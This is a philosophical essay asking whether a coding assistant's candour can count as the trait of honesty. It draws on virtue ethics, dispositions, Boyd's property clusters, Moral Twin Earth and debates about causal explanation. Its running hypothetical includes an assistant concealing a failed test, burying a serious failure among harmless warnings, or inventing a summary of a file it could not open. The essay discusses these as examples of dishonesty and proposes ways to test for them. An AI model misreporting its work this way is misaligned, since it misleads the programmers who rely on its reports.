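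In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book II, chapter 4), Aristotle argued that someone can do a just act without doing it as a just person would, much as someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or at another person's dictation without having mastered grammar. He was answering a puzzle about his claim that people become just by doing just acts, since anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already. To act from virtue, he held, people must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. He set fewer conditions for the crafts, because what a craftsman makes can be good whatever his intentions.

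As a piece of craftsmanship, the coding assistant's closing message is good if it tells the programmer what she needs to know. Aristotle's conditions for virtuous action concern the agent, and some are harder to apply to a model than others. To meet the knowledge condition, the model would at least have to register the failed test as a failure, not just copy the last lines of the output. Firmness resembles the dispositions of glass and wire, and researchers can test it by changing the prompt and repeating the task. The hardest condition to apply is that the agent choose candour for its own sake. Aristotle thought people acquire virtues through practice, and training that rewards candour is similar. But he expected practice to produce someone who values just acts for themselves, and nobody yet knows what would count as valuing something for itself in a network.

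Maria Alvarez argued in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?* (2017) that character traits differ from physical dispositions in their manifestations, triggers and causal bases. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, but it would be strange to call someone generous who had never done or felt anything generous. A glass needs a blow to break, whereas a curious person goes looking for things to be curious about. The structure of glass explains its fragility, but nobody can point to a structure in the body that explains generosity in the same way.

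The requirement that a trait must already have shown itself fits models badly. Suppose a company copies a set of weights and uses only one of the two copies. Under this requirement, the copy in use may be honest while the unused one is not, although they are identical and would write the same messages. The requirement makes sense for people, who become generous partly by acting generously. A finished copy of a model does not acquire its dispositions through use, so the requirement may reflect how people get their traits more than what a trait is.

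### Traits and reasons

A natural way to distinguish character traits from other tendencies is by their connection with reasons. In *Can Character Traits Be Based on Brute Psychological Facts?*, Fileva starts from this connection. Someone who stays off a plane because of an incapacitating fear of heights is not a coward, and calling a person kind credits him with treating other people's feelings as reasons to act. Always putting more weight on the right foot is a consistent habit but not a character trait. Philosophers call the missing feature reasons-responsiveness, which means that conduct changes when, and because, the reasons for it change.

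Fileva nevertheless concludes that traits need not come from reasons. Some people's homophobia consists of a disgust that no argument produced, and it is still homophobia. She rejects several ways to distinguish such traits from phobias. The strength of the urge doesn't distinguish them, because a proud person may find groveling harder than someone afraid of spiders finds touching one. Openness to argument doesn't either, because therapists treat fear of flying partly by going over the evidence that planes are safe. She proposes instead that a disposition belongs to character if there are normative reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against having it. If rats evolved to suffer humiliation as people do, the revulsion many of us feel toward them would become a moral failing without any change in how it arises.

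Fileva thinks virtues can work this way too. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn cannot bring himself to give up Jim, who is escaping slavery, although Huck believes he ought to. On her reading, an attachment he does not endorse stops him. There are strong moral reasons to protect Jim, but no evidence that Huck acts on them.

If she is right, the assistant's candour could be a trait even if it is a reflex left over from training. But she also says that normative reasons apply to us only because we can reflect on our dispositions and control them, and it is unsettled whether a model can do this in the sense her argument requires. If it cannot, the reasons for candour may apply only to the company that sells the assistant.

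One can test whether behaviour follows reasons without knowing its inner causes. Suppose two software tests fail, one because the patch puts wrong amounts on invoices and the other because a file of sample data is out of date. An assistant that responds to reasons would report the invoice problem first and mention the sample data briefly. If the testers then changed the task so that the sample data mattered more, the order should change. An assistant with a fixed habit would list both failures in the order they appeared. The test shows only that the messages vary with the reasons, but a count of frank messages cannot show this.

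### Whether acts or traits come first

Mueller (2025), in *Rethinking Epistemic Responsibilist Virtue*, asks whether Laura is conscientious because she always hands in her work on time, or hands it in on time because she is conscientious. On the traditional view, the trait comes first, and an act is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous trait. Mueller reverses this for intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness. In her example, a friend who opposes welfare cuts listens carefully to a speaker who wants them, and asks him to say more, because she wants to understand. We would call this open-minded without first finding out whether she usually behaves this way, but not if she had listened only because she was afraid to interrupt.

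Mueller holds that a virtuous act needs a good motive but need not come from a standing trait, and she defines the trait by the acts. A person is open-minded if she would act open-mindedly, from the right motive, in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations. This definition adds a motive to Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, and someone still has to choose which situations are relevant.

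The definition makes virtue a matter of degree. A scholar may be conscientious about Camus but careless about Foucault, and the trait comes closer to conscientiousness without qualification as it covers more kinds of situation. Mueller quotes Abrol Fairweather's objection that narrow traits earn little praise, since someone honest only at work is hardly admirable for honesty. Mueller replies that people do admire narrow excellence, such as David Attenborough's attentiveness to wildlife, whatever he is like elsewhere.

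Similarly, the coding assistant might be highly honest about test results and less honest about files it could not open. But Mueller's definition of a virtue still requires both a disposition to be motivated by truth and a disposition to act accordingly, with the motive setting off the act. Without the motive, her account would describe only a reliable disposition.

Christian Miller also reduces traits to something more basic, but to mental dispositions instead of acts. On his view, a trait is identical to a cluster of narrower dispositions to form particular beliefs and desires. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* argues that any such account faces a dilemma in explaining why certain dispositions make up honesty and not, say, compassion. If the explanation mentions honesty, it is circular, and if it doesn't, it will have counterexamples.

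One of the paper's counterexamples is a hermit in the Egyptian desert who normally fasts strictly but, having already eaten with six visitors, urges another to eat with him. A list of temperate dispositions that included eating moderately would exclude him, but the man who told the story admired the hermit's control over his appetite. Another of the paper's counterexamples is Mother Theresa, imagined as someone who gives nearly all her waking hours to the poor because she believes that God has commanded it. She would fail one of Miller's own conditions for generosity, which is going beyond what morality requires. Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House* presents the opposite problem. She has the dispositions of a philanthropist, but her own children are hungry and dirty, and few readers would call her generous.

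The paper favors a view it calls hylomorphic, from the Greek words for matter and form. A trait consists of narrower dispositions given form by a goal, much as a statue consists of clay given a certain shape. The hermit's fasting and feasting both belong to temperance because both serve the goal of governing his appetite.

A checklist for honest assistants would go wrong in the same ways. Judged by the rule "mention every failed test", an assistant is dishonest if it leaves out a failure because the programmer has just said that she knows about it and wants only news, and honest if it buries a serious failure among forty harmless warnings. Both judgments are wrong, because the point of mentioning failures is to avoid giving the programmer a false picture.

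I don't think the dilemma refutes every reductive account, though. Someone could include the goal in the list, as a disposition to adjust one's messages in whatever way keeps the programmer from being misled. On the paper's view, the goal would then play the role of the trait, so the disagreement becomes partly verbal. Whether a model's candid messages have a common source would still be an empirical question.

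### Naming something before knowing what it is

Honesty is a high-level property: it belongs to a whole person or system but depends on facts about the parts. If two agents differ in honesty, something else about them or their circumstances must differ too. But quite different parts can support the same high-level property, just as a clock can keep time with a pendulum, a quartz crystal or a beam of caesium atoms. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it means that a network's lack of biological neurons does not by itself show that it lacks honesty.

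Different mechanisms can produce the same trait, and they fail in different conditions. A pendulum clock that is accurate in the hall will be useless on a ship, while a quartz watch will be fine. Similarly, a person and a model could be equally candid in ordinary work and then differ under a kind of pressure that neither has met before. So although we can call both candid, we can't infer that their candour will fail in the same conditions.

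People can also refer to a property before they know its nature. In 1700 nobody knew that water was H₂O, yet people could be right or wrong about whether a clear liquid was water. They could refer to water because they were in regular contact with it. Health is probably a better comparison for character. Doctors could tell many healthy people from sick ones long before they understood the difference. Health turned out to involve many bodily conditions that tend to support one another, rather than a single hidden ingredient, and it has no sharp boundary.

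Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, analysed such properties as homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Some of the properties may make the others more likely, or one underlying process may produce them all. A thing can belong to the kind while lacking a few of the properties, and in some borderline cases there may be no correct answer about whether it belongs. Biological species are the standard example. A white, three-legged tiger is still a tiger, and tigers' features occur together because of common descent, interbreeding and shared development. People could recognise tigers without knowing about these causes.

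Boyd proposed that moral goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, together with the social arrangements that help sustain them. Treating a single virtue as such a cluster extends his view, and the extension could fail even if he was right about goodness.

### Honesty as a cluster

If honesty is a property cluster, an honest coding assistant should show most of the following:

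| Property | What it would look like in the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Claims only what it has grounds for | It does not report a pass for a test that it never ran |
| Admits its mistakes | It mentions the failed test |
| Admits what it could not do | It mentions that a file would not open |
| Does not mislead with true statements | It puts the invoice failure ahead of the harmless warnings |
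| Corrects false impressions | It speaks up when the programmer's thanks show that she thinks every test passed |
| Stays candid at a cost | It reports the failure when nobody is likely to check |

Several things might keep these properties together in people. Lies are hard to keep consistent, a reputation for one kind of dishonesty spoils trust in general, parents teach the whole group under one name, and some people care about the truth. In a language model, the properties might go together because they do so in the human writing it learned from, or because developers rewarded each one separately. Training experiments can help decide between these explanations by changing one behaviour and observing the rest.

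A simpler test is to look for the pattern across many assistants. Suppose that out of 100 assistants, 60 nearly always mention failed tests and 50 nearly always mention files that would not open. If the habits are unrelated, about 30 assistants should have both, so about 50% of those that mention failed tests would also mention files that would not open, the same share as among all 100. If 45 have both instead, the share is 75% among the assistants that mention failed tests (45 of 60) and 12.5% among the others (5 of 40).

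That would be evidence that the habits are connected, but not yet that honesty connects them. The more capable assistants might mention both because they lose track of less, and the same ability could make them better at deceiving. Talkative assistants might mention everything, in which case message length would connect the habits. Or the hundred products might run on three underlying models, which would make three independent cases instead of a hundred.

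Several results would suggest that there is no cluster. The habits might vary independently among assistants of similar ability and talkativeness. Or training that made an assistant franker about failed tests might leave its other habits unchanged, or make them worse. The programmer could then still say that the assistant reports failed tests, but calling it "honest" would imply connections that did not exist. A third possibility is that models have a cluster made up of different habits. Admitting mistakes might go with admitting limits but not with staying candid at a cost. It would then be better to invent a new word for models than to stretch the meaning of "honest".

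### Whether ignorance protects the claim

A sceptic may suspect that "partly unknown" is an excuse, because each time the assistant conceals a failure, its defender could reply that honesty has a deeper, undiscovered nature that the assistant still has.

Words for things whose nature was unknown have sometimes failed to pick out a single real thing. People used "jade" for what they took to be one kind of stone, but mineralogists later found that it was two, jadeite and nephrite. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things were supposed to release, but no such substance exists. "Honest", when applied to a model, could similarly turn out to cover two unrelated tendencies, or nothing that deserves the name.

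However, a word can fail in these ways only if its users commit themselves to something. The nature of health was long unknown, but a doctor who insisted that a feverish patient was healthy in some undiscovered way would be misusing the word. The mechanism behind the assistant's honesty may remain unknown, but at least some of its signs must be known. The programmer can write down beforehand which messages about unopened files she expects and which would count against her claim that the assistant is honest. She can also agree to blame a mask, such as an instruction to sound positive, only if she can find it or show its effect by removing it. If the assistant then invents a summary of a file that would not open, and nothing discouraged it from admitting the problem, her claim has lost support.

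### Moral Twin Earth

A different challenge concerns how a word gets attached to a property that nobody can define. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean XYZ, so they are not disagreeing with us. In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story to ethics. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" to guide their choices much as we do, but a different property regulates how they use it. For example, a theory about consequences might describe the property that regulates our use, while a theory about duties describes the one that regulates theirs.

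If such causal connections determine what a word refers to, "good" refers to different properties in the two places, so someone here who calls an act good does not disagree with someone there who denies it. Yet it seems clear that they do disagree. According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons believe that this undermines "virtually any metaphysically naturalist version of moral realism", meaning nearly any view on which moral facts exist and are part of the natural world.

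The same problem could arise for "honest" in a more realistic case. Suppose one company calls an assistant honest if it does not leave users with a false picture, and another calls it honest if every sentence it writes is true. The companies will give opposite verdicts on the message with forty harmless warnings. They need not disagree about the facts, since both can see that every sentence is true and that the programmer will miss the failure. As descriptions, their uses of "honest" are two different words with the same spelling. But each company also uses the word to decide which messages to reward in training, and they disagree about that. Giving the words different spellings would not end the dispute. The thought experiment therefore does little to weaken the claim that there is a descriptive cluster, but it gives us much more reason to doubt that discovering the cluster would tell us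 what to praise.

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd by pointing out that his theory of reference includes an epistemic condition that critics usually overlook. Roughly, a word refers to a property only if causal connections tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The property's influence on how people use the word now isn't enough. So before concluding that the two companies refer to different things, we would need to know how their beliefs would change over time. If experience with misled customers would gradually lead the second company to count buried failures as dishonest, both companies may have been talking about the same property all along.

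Someone could also accept that the words refer to different properties. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Boyd's remark that what each community was investigating would still be independent of its theories and beliefs. This keeps the facts objective, but it doesn't answer Sharon Street's complaint that nothing independent of both sides' attitudes would determine whose sense of "good" is better, which is the question the two companies care about.

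*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* offers an Aristotelian reply that treats "good" as an attributive adjective, one whose meaning depends on the noun it goes with. A good knife is good as a knife, and moral goodness is a way of being good as a human being. This would explain how people here and on Moral Twin Earth can disagree, since they are talking about the same subject. But a coding assistant is not a human being, so the reply leaves open what standard the assistant's traits should meet.

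### From a trait to a virtue

Calling an assistant's candour a virtue evaluates the trait as well as describing it, and no number of messages in which the assistant reports its errors will establish that evaluation without further premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* sets out G. E. Moore's classic argument for this gap between description and evaluation. Whatever natural property someone proposes as the definition of goodness, such as promoting human welfare, one can still sensibly ask whether something with that property is good, so "good" does not seem to mean the same as the name of the property.

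Moore's argument counts against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls analytic naturalism, the claim that moral statements are synonymous with complicated scientific ones. Boyd's view does not require them to be synonymous. Water is H₂O even though "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and goodness might similarly be a natural property even though the word "good" is not defined as that property. Someone would still have to argue that goodness is that property, and a list of the assistant's messages is not such an argument.

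To conclude that an assistant has a virtue because it reports its errors, we must assume at least that it is good for programmers to have a true picture of the work and that the reports help them get one. The second assumption can be false even if the assistant does report its errors. It might send every failed test to the firm's customers, for example, or produce the forty warnings.

### Virtues for machines

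Which virtues a model could have depends on how strictly we define virtue. In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst (2024) argues that the debate has focused too narrowly on Aristotelian moral virtue. He defines virtues broadly as excellent dispositions and classifies them by domain, norm and mode. The domain may be moral, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), aesthetic or practical. The norm is whatever makes the disposition excellent, such as resemblance to an admirable person, good use of the agent's own capacities or contribution to a community's harmony. The mode is either reliabilist, which requires the disposition to reliably produce good results, or responsibilist, which requires good motivation.

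The coding assistant could plausibly have a practical or epistemic virtue of the reliabilist kind if it reliably gave programmers the information they needed. Ohlhorst compares the virtues of existing systems to those of a knife, which cuts well, rather than those of a knight. He also thought that the models he discussed, such as early versions of ChatGPT, could not reason, plan or really solve problems. That view no longer fits current systems, but the classification does not depend on it.

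Even the kind of virtue a knife can have requires more than good results. On Ernest Sosa's account, which Ohlhorst draws on, an attempt must succeed because of the agent's competence. A separate program that appends the test results to each message would not give the model this competence. Sosa also allows for auxiliary virtues, which put other competences in a position to work well. Ohlhorst's example is a plug-in that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia. A habit of rerunning the tests before writing the closing message would play the same role. Ohlhorst calls such virtues responsibilist in a weakened sense, because they improve reliability without any reflection on reasons.

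Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, set a much higher standard. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could have something like the good habits that Aristotle called natural virtue, which they call "nice teenager" morality. But they deny that it could have phronesis, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation when habits and rules don't settle the matter. Aristotle observed that people may do just acts without being just, and Groff and Symons think machines will remain in that position. They argue that no rule could specify the wise choice in every situation, and that a trained system can only follow rules or extrapolate from examples. Training it to respect individuals and to be fair does not teach it which should prevail when a hospital must allocate scarce resources. Examples of how to settle such conflicts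 could themselves conflict, and the system would then need some further way to settle those.

The regress is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to write wisdom down as an ordered list of principles, but it is less clear whether it applies to a trained network. A network that adjusts its answer to many features of a case at once need not choose a principle and then look up which principle ranks higher. Mueller uses a neural network to illustrate how a person becomes open-minded, with experience strengthening some connections and weakening others. If people acquire virtues in roughly this way, the fact that a network learns by adjusting connections does not by itself show that it lacks a virtue. Groff and Symons also hold that phronesis is a power that no set of regular sequences, even probabilistic ones, could capture. This gives them a further defence, but it makes their conclusion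 depend on a disputed metaphysics as well as on facts about machine learning.

Groff and Symons's examples are also from 2022 and 2023. One is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that learned to follow 19 rules but could not decide between them when they conflicted. That finding covers only one system, and later systems need their own tests. Groff and Symons have a stronger case when they argue that success in routine cases would not be enough. An assistant that always puts customer-facing failures first would do well for months, then give low priority to a fault that silently deletes the backups.

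Schuurman (2023), in *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can behave in accordance with virtue but cannot genuinely be virtuous, because it cannot be a moral agent. He proposes "virtue-by-proxy", in which virtuous programmers design systems that imitate certain virtues. This gives developers a sensible aim and places responsibility with people. But it fits a network whose candour may have arisen in ways nobody intended less well than a machine whose builders understand what they have put into it.

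A model that imitates an admirable person could also learn her habits without her judgement. Rusnak and Seals (2024), in *EudAImonia*, contrast learning universal principles with imitating an admirable person's character, and they add that such people exemplify virtue well because they have matured in intellectual virtue. A model trained on a candid engineer's messages could learn to mention failed tests without learning to judge which failures matter. In most projects, its messages would be the same with or without that judgement. To tell the difference, a tester would need cases like the hermit's, in which someone with good judgement would depart from the habit.

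## Whether a character trait can explain behaviour

A character trait may only rename the behaviour it is meant to explain. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a medical candidate says that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it has the power to put people to sleep. Similarly, if a programmer says that her coding assistant mentioned a failed test "because it is honest", she may have said only that it reports failures because it is the kind of thing that reports failures.

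### The charge of circularity

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the traits in the five-factor model explain behaviour. The model, probably the most influential scheme for describing personality, places people on five scales: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Researchers arrived at such scales partly by studying the adjectives people use for one another and partly through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated answers. Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, accepts that past patterns of behaviour help to predict later ones but denies that a person's place on one of these scales explains what the person does.

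One of his examples is the claim that a factory makes more goods than another because it is more productive. Being more productive means making more goods, so the claim explains nothing. He borrows the phrase "verbal magic" from the psychologist John Maze to describe naming a kind of event and then using the name as if it explained the event.

Boag holds that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so we must be able to describe the cause by what it is and not just by what it does. The molecular structure of glass meets this requirement because a chemist can describe it without mentioning breaking. Fragility and a tendency to gossip do not meet it. Treating the tendency as something inside the person who gossips is what Boag calls reification, or mistaking a relation between a person and certain situations for a property of the person.

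Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, the best-known defenders of the five-factor model of personality, agreed that a mere summary of behaviour cannot explain it, but replied that traits are the behaviour's underlying causes. They declined to identify traits with anything in the brain, since the same trait might rest on different mechanisms in different people, or even in Martians. They also held that we can only infer traits from behaviour and experience. Boag answers that we can then describe a trait only by the behaviour it is supposed to cause, so evidence can no more refute it than it can refute the existence of the soul.

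A character trait can explain the same behaviour it was inferred from. Someone who sees fresh footprints in the snow infers that a person walked past and explains the footprints by the walk, even if they are her only evidence. This is a good explanation because the walk could have left other traces and something else could have made the prints. A programmer can likewise infer honesty from a model's frank messages about failed tests and use it to explain them, provided that honesty would also show itself elsewhere. She would deserve Molière's ridicule if she refused to let anything but those messages count for or against her claim.

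### What the answer rules out

Boag's other objection is that telling the truth seems to be part of what "honest" means. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, grants that a dormitive virtue, by definition, generally puts people to sleep. But it is not true by definition that a particular smoker fell asleep because of the dormitive virtue in his opium, since he might have taken caffeine and stayed awake, or fallen asleep from exhaustion. McKitrick, in *The metaphysics of dispositions*, adds that a cause is still a cause when its effect is named after it, as when too much sun causes sunburn.

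Even if honest assistants report failures by definition, "the assistant reported this failure because it is honest" is false if the message came from something other than the assistant's own tendencies. According to McKitrick, Frank Jackson made this point about glass, arguing that citing its fragility tells us the breaking was due to the nature of the glass and not to some peculiarity of the blow. The assistant's message might, for example, have come from an instruction in the system prompt to list every failure, or from a mimic, such as a separate program that appends the test results. When the programmer says "because it is honest", a colleague learns that she has ruled out such alternatives, or thinks she has.

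Explaining behaviour by a character trait is useful but incomplete. Fileva's *Two Senses of "Why"* gives an example. Your co-worker Jill frowns at you, and you learn that she also frowns at Paul, Sarah and the people who sell her coffee. From this you can tell that you haven't done something to annoy her. But Jill does not frown at you *because* she frowns at Paul. The pattern shows that the cause is in Jill, but the cause itself can remain unknown, or what Fileva calls a black box.

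McCrae and Costa thought that a trait explanation is useful because of its "surplus meaning", the inferences it permits beyond the behaviour already observed. Calling the assistant honest permits such inferences, but saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", as Molière's candidate does, permits no inference beyond the sleep itself.

Boag objects that patterns A, B and C may allow us to predict D without giving us any information about the factors that contribute to it. He is right that prediction is not enough to explain behaviour, since we can predict a storm from a falling barometer even though the barometer does nothing to cause it.

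His own requirement seems too strict, though. In 1866 Gregor Mendel used hereditary factors to explain the proportions of purple and white flowers in successive generations of peas. Nobody knew what the factors were made of, so he described them by what they did. Each plant has two, passes one to each offspring, and has white flowers only if both are of the white kind. This account explained why purple parents sometimes had white offspring, and further crosses could have contradicted it. A description by effects can therefore explain behaviour if it is specific enough to be shown wrong. "Honest" explains more than the dormitive virtue and less than Mendel's factors, and how much it explains depends on how much the person using the word is prepared to infer from it.

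### Traits and reasons

When people ask why an agent did something, they often want to know the agent's reasons. According to Fileva, they may also want to know why the agent acted on one reason rather than another, and traits are uniquely suited to explaining this. Suppose Abe finds a stranger's wallet with $200 in it and returns it. He had a reason to return it and a reason to keep the money, and neither choice would have been irrational. "He is honest" explains why he acted on the first reason. If Abe instead found his own lost wallet and picked it up, nobody would explain that by his character, because it is the only sensible thing to do.

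Explaining behaviour by a trait also implies something about the kind of reason behind it. A man who gives his supervisor a birthday card may be kind or obsequious, depending on his motive. Fileva argues that in some cases the conduct fits a trait but the trait does not explain it. A sleepwalker who goes through his wife's files is not curious, and someone whose brain a neuroscientist secretly controls is not vain, however steadily he seeks admiration.

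Her account also shows that a trait can explain behaviour even when everyone has it, contrary to the common idea that traits exist to tell people apart. If everyone told the truth under strong pressure to lie, honesty would no longer distinguish anyone, but it could still explain each person's truthfulness, since each could have lied without being irrational.

Similarly, if the coding assistant had to enter the number of failed tests before it could submit its closing message, the number would reveal little about its honesty. A message that it can write freely is more informative, especially when there is a reason to leave the failures out, such as an instruction to be brief or a user who has asked for good news. If the assistant does not act for reasons at all, its candour would not count as honesty on Fileva's account of character-trait explanations.

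*Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* (2015), a conference paper, applies the idea of explaining by reasons to the psychologists' dispute. It argues that we explain behaviour by personality when we show how the behaviour fits a coherent pattern that makes sense of why a rational being would act that way. On this account, material causes may explain how someone came to have a personality, but traits can explain behaviour without being reduced to those causes. Researchers had assumed that they must either make that reduction or admit that traits explain nothing.

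This view rejects Boag's demand, and it describes well how biographers and friends explain people. Its weakness is that behaviour can fit a pattern that did not produce it. Abe might have an honest man's reasons for returning the wallet but return it only because the owner is beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that, for this sort of reason, most philosophers think psychological explanation depends on mental states actually causing behaviour, though some dissent. The difficulty is greater for language models. They learn from so much human writing that their messages will tend to make sense as the conduct of some recognisable sort of person, whatever produced them.

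### Whether the trait does any of the causing

An old doubt about whether traits can be causes is that they last too long. Ryle pointed out that a man may be polite for forty years, so his politeness cannot explain why he passed the salt at a particular moment. We need an event to explain that, such as his hearing a neighbour ask for it. Kistler replies that lasting conditions contribute to effects as much as changes do. A copper wire's resistance, for example, stays the same all day but helps determine how much current flows.

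A more serious argument comes from Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*. As McKitrick sets it out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every disposition has a causal basis.
2. The basis is distinct from the disposition.
3. In the triggering circumstances, the basis is sufficient for the manifestation.
4. If one set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other property helps to cause it.
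5. Therefore dispositions do not help to cause their manifestations.

The second premise relies on multiple realisation. An eggshell and a wine glass, for example, are both fragile but differ in structure. The third premise looks especially strong for language models, because the weights, the context and the random seed determine every word of the closing message. Whatever features of the weights underlie the assistant's honesty, those features and the failed test are enough to produce the frank message. The argument concludes that the honesty itself plays no part in causing it.

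Jaegwon Kim made the fourth premise, known as the exclusion principle, famous through an argument about the mind. The argument also assumes that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and that mental properties are distinct from physical ones. Its last assumption is that human actions do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes, as a death does when two assassins' bullets arrive together. Together with the exclusion principle, these assumptions seem to imply that what we think and want never moves our bodies.

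Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* uses a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel to illustrate the principle that a thing makes no difference to an event if something else had already guaranteed it. At dawn, the boy stands at the top of his grandparents' house and commands the town to wake. Windows light up and the courthouse clock strikes, but his command made no difference to the clock, because its machinery had already guaranteed that it would strike. By the same principle, his decision to point a finger makes no difference to the finger, because the state of his nerves and muscles had already guaranteed that it would move. If this argument works, people's honesty never makes them tell the truth either. The argument therefore gives no special reason to doubt that a model's honesty can explain its behaviour, and such a sweeping conclusion is some reason to suspect a false premise.

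McKitrick rejects the exclusion principle. She imagines a crude scale that shows only whether a parcel exceeds a limit of 20 pounds. Someone puts a 21-pound parcel on it, and the scale indicates that it is too heavy. The exclusion principle allows only one cause of this, either the parcel's weighing 21 pounds or its weighing over 20 pounds, but it is hard to see why we should choose. Two assassins are separate causes of a death, and it would be a strange coincidence if every death had two. But the two weights are properties of one parcel, and anything that weighs 21 pounds must also weigh over 20 pounds.

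McKitrick provisionally adopts an account on which a property helps to cause an effect only if it belongs to a minimal set of properties that, given the laws of nature, is sufficient for that effect. There may be several such sets, so the assistant's honesty could belong to one, together with the failed test and the absence of interference, while details of its weights belong to another. She concedes that dispositions meet this condition trivially and that the account needs a further one, which she does not supply. Her defence removes an obstacle to saying that honesty made a difference, but it does not help establish whether it did.

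### Making a difference

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a compromise in *Program Explanation* (1990). They agreed that the basis causes the effect, but argued that the high-level property can still explain the effect by ensuring that some basis is there to cause it. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. One molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but the water's temperature practically guaranteed that some molecule would. Someone who knows only about that one molecule doesn't know this. The name comes from a comparison with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen in a machine without itself moving any electrons.

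On this view, honesty explains the assistant's message if it ensured that something in the network would produce a frank message, even if not by this exact route. To look for evidence of this, the tester could vary the route by renaming the files, changing the programming language and running the task with many different seeds. If the assistant nearly always reports the failure, something more general than one lucky path through the network is responsible. If it reports the failure only when the word "FAILED" appears in capitals, honesty did not ensure the message.

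Yablo goes further and argues that the high-level property is often the better candidate for the cause. In his best-known example, a trainer has taught a pigeon named Sophie to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at crimson, so the target's being red fits the effect better. Its being coloured is too general, because she would have ignored a blue target.

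Yablo makes this precise with the idea of screening off. One possible cause *x* screens off another, *y*, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had *x* occurred without *y*. Redness screens off scarlet, since Sophie would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. He counts redness as a *part* of scarlet because anything scarlet is red and something more. A cause is proportional to its effect if none of its parts screens it off and it screens off everything that contains it as a part.

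If the assistant would still have sent a frank message with slightly different weights, as long as it was still honest, then its honesty screens off the exact weights. So far this favours the programmer. But honesty includes a narrower disposition to report failed tests, and the assistant would still have sent this message if it had only that disposition. By Yablo's principle, the narrower disposition is therefore a better candidate than honesty for the cause of this one message. However, it is also very close to a dormitive virtue, a disposition identified only by the effect it is supposed to explain.

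A trait word often explains a single act poorly but is better at explaining why many different acts go together. Suppose that an AI assistant reported a failed test on Monday, an unreadable file on Tuesday and its own earlier mistake on Wednesday. A disposition to report failed tests accounts only for Monday's report. If a single tendency to avoid misleading the programmer lies behind all three reports, that tendency is the proportional cause of the pattern.

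Philosophers disagree about how far to rely on proportionality. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) reports an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If a quantity *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22, then *X* being 3 is more specific than *Y* being 6 requires. Yet when *X* is 3, it still seems true that this causes *Y* to be 6. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, offers counterexamples to Yablo's account and prefers theories on which mental states and their physical realisers do not compete to be causes. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that anyone who wants to rescue high-level causes from exclusion should rely on something other than proportionality.

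James Woodward, the leading defender of interventionism, has a more modest version of proportionality. Interventionism holds that *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. An intervention is a change to *X* that affects *Y* only through *X*. His book *Causation with a Human Face*, as The Brains Blog presents it, distinguishes two faults in causal claims. One is asserting a dependence that does not exist, as when someone says that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured. The other is omitting a dependence that does exist, as when someone says that she pecked because it was scarlet. On Woodward's view, the claim about scarlet is less informative but not false, so proportionality becomes a matter of degree.

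Two assistants may report failed tests equally often for different reasons. Assistant A has learned to repeat test results, while assistant B keeps its messages consistent with what happened during the task. If a programmer says that A reported a failure because it is honest, she implies that A would also admit that it could not open a file, but a habit of repeating test results gives no reason to expect that. If she says that B reported a failure because it repeats test results, she leaves out that B would also report other parts of the task accurately.

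To test whether honesty affects an assistant's messages, an interventionist would change its honesty, keep everything else that affects the messages the same, and see whether the messages change. This is difficult because retraining that makes an assistant franker may also make it wordier or more cautious. Researchers can also alter the activity inside a network while it runs, which may be more precise than retraining.

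The word "honesty" may also cover more than one trait. Medical researchers once asked whether total cholesterol causes heart disease, but the answer depends on which kind of cholesterol has risen. If training an assistant to write only true sentences led it to bury failures under harmless warnings, while training it not to mislead led it to put the failures first, "raising its honesty" would have no single effect, and we would have to name the two changes separately.

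Developers could run experiments to gather the kind of evidence interventionism requires, without first settling whether a disposition causes anything that its underlying basis doesn't already cause. A sceptic about high-level causes can accept every result of these experiments and dispute only whether the disposition should be called a "cause".

### Whether goodness explains anything

"Honest" is also a word of praise, and philosophers separately disagree about whether the moral side of such words explains anything. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and thinks that this is wrong. The physicist needs the proton to explain why she saw the trail. Harman argued that what the children did and how the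 second observer was brought up to react are enough to explain his thought, so whether the act really was wrong seems irrelevant to the explanation.

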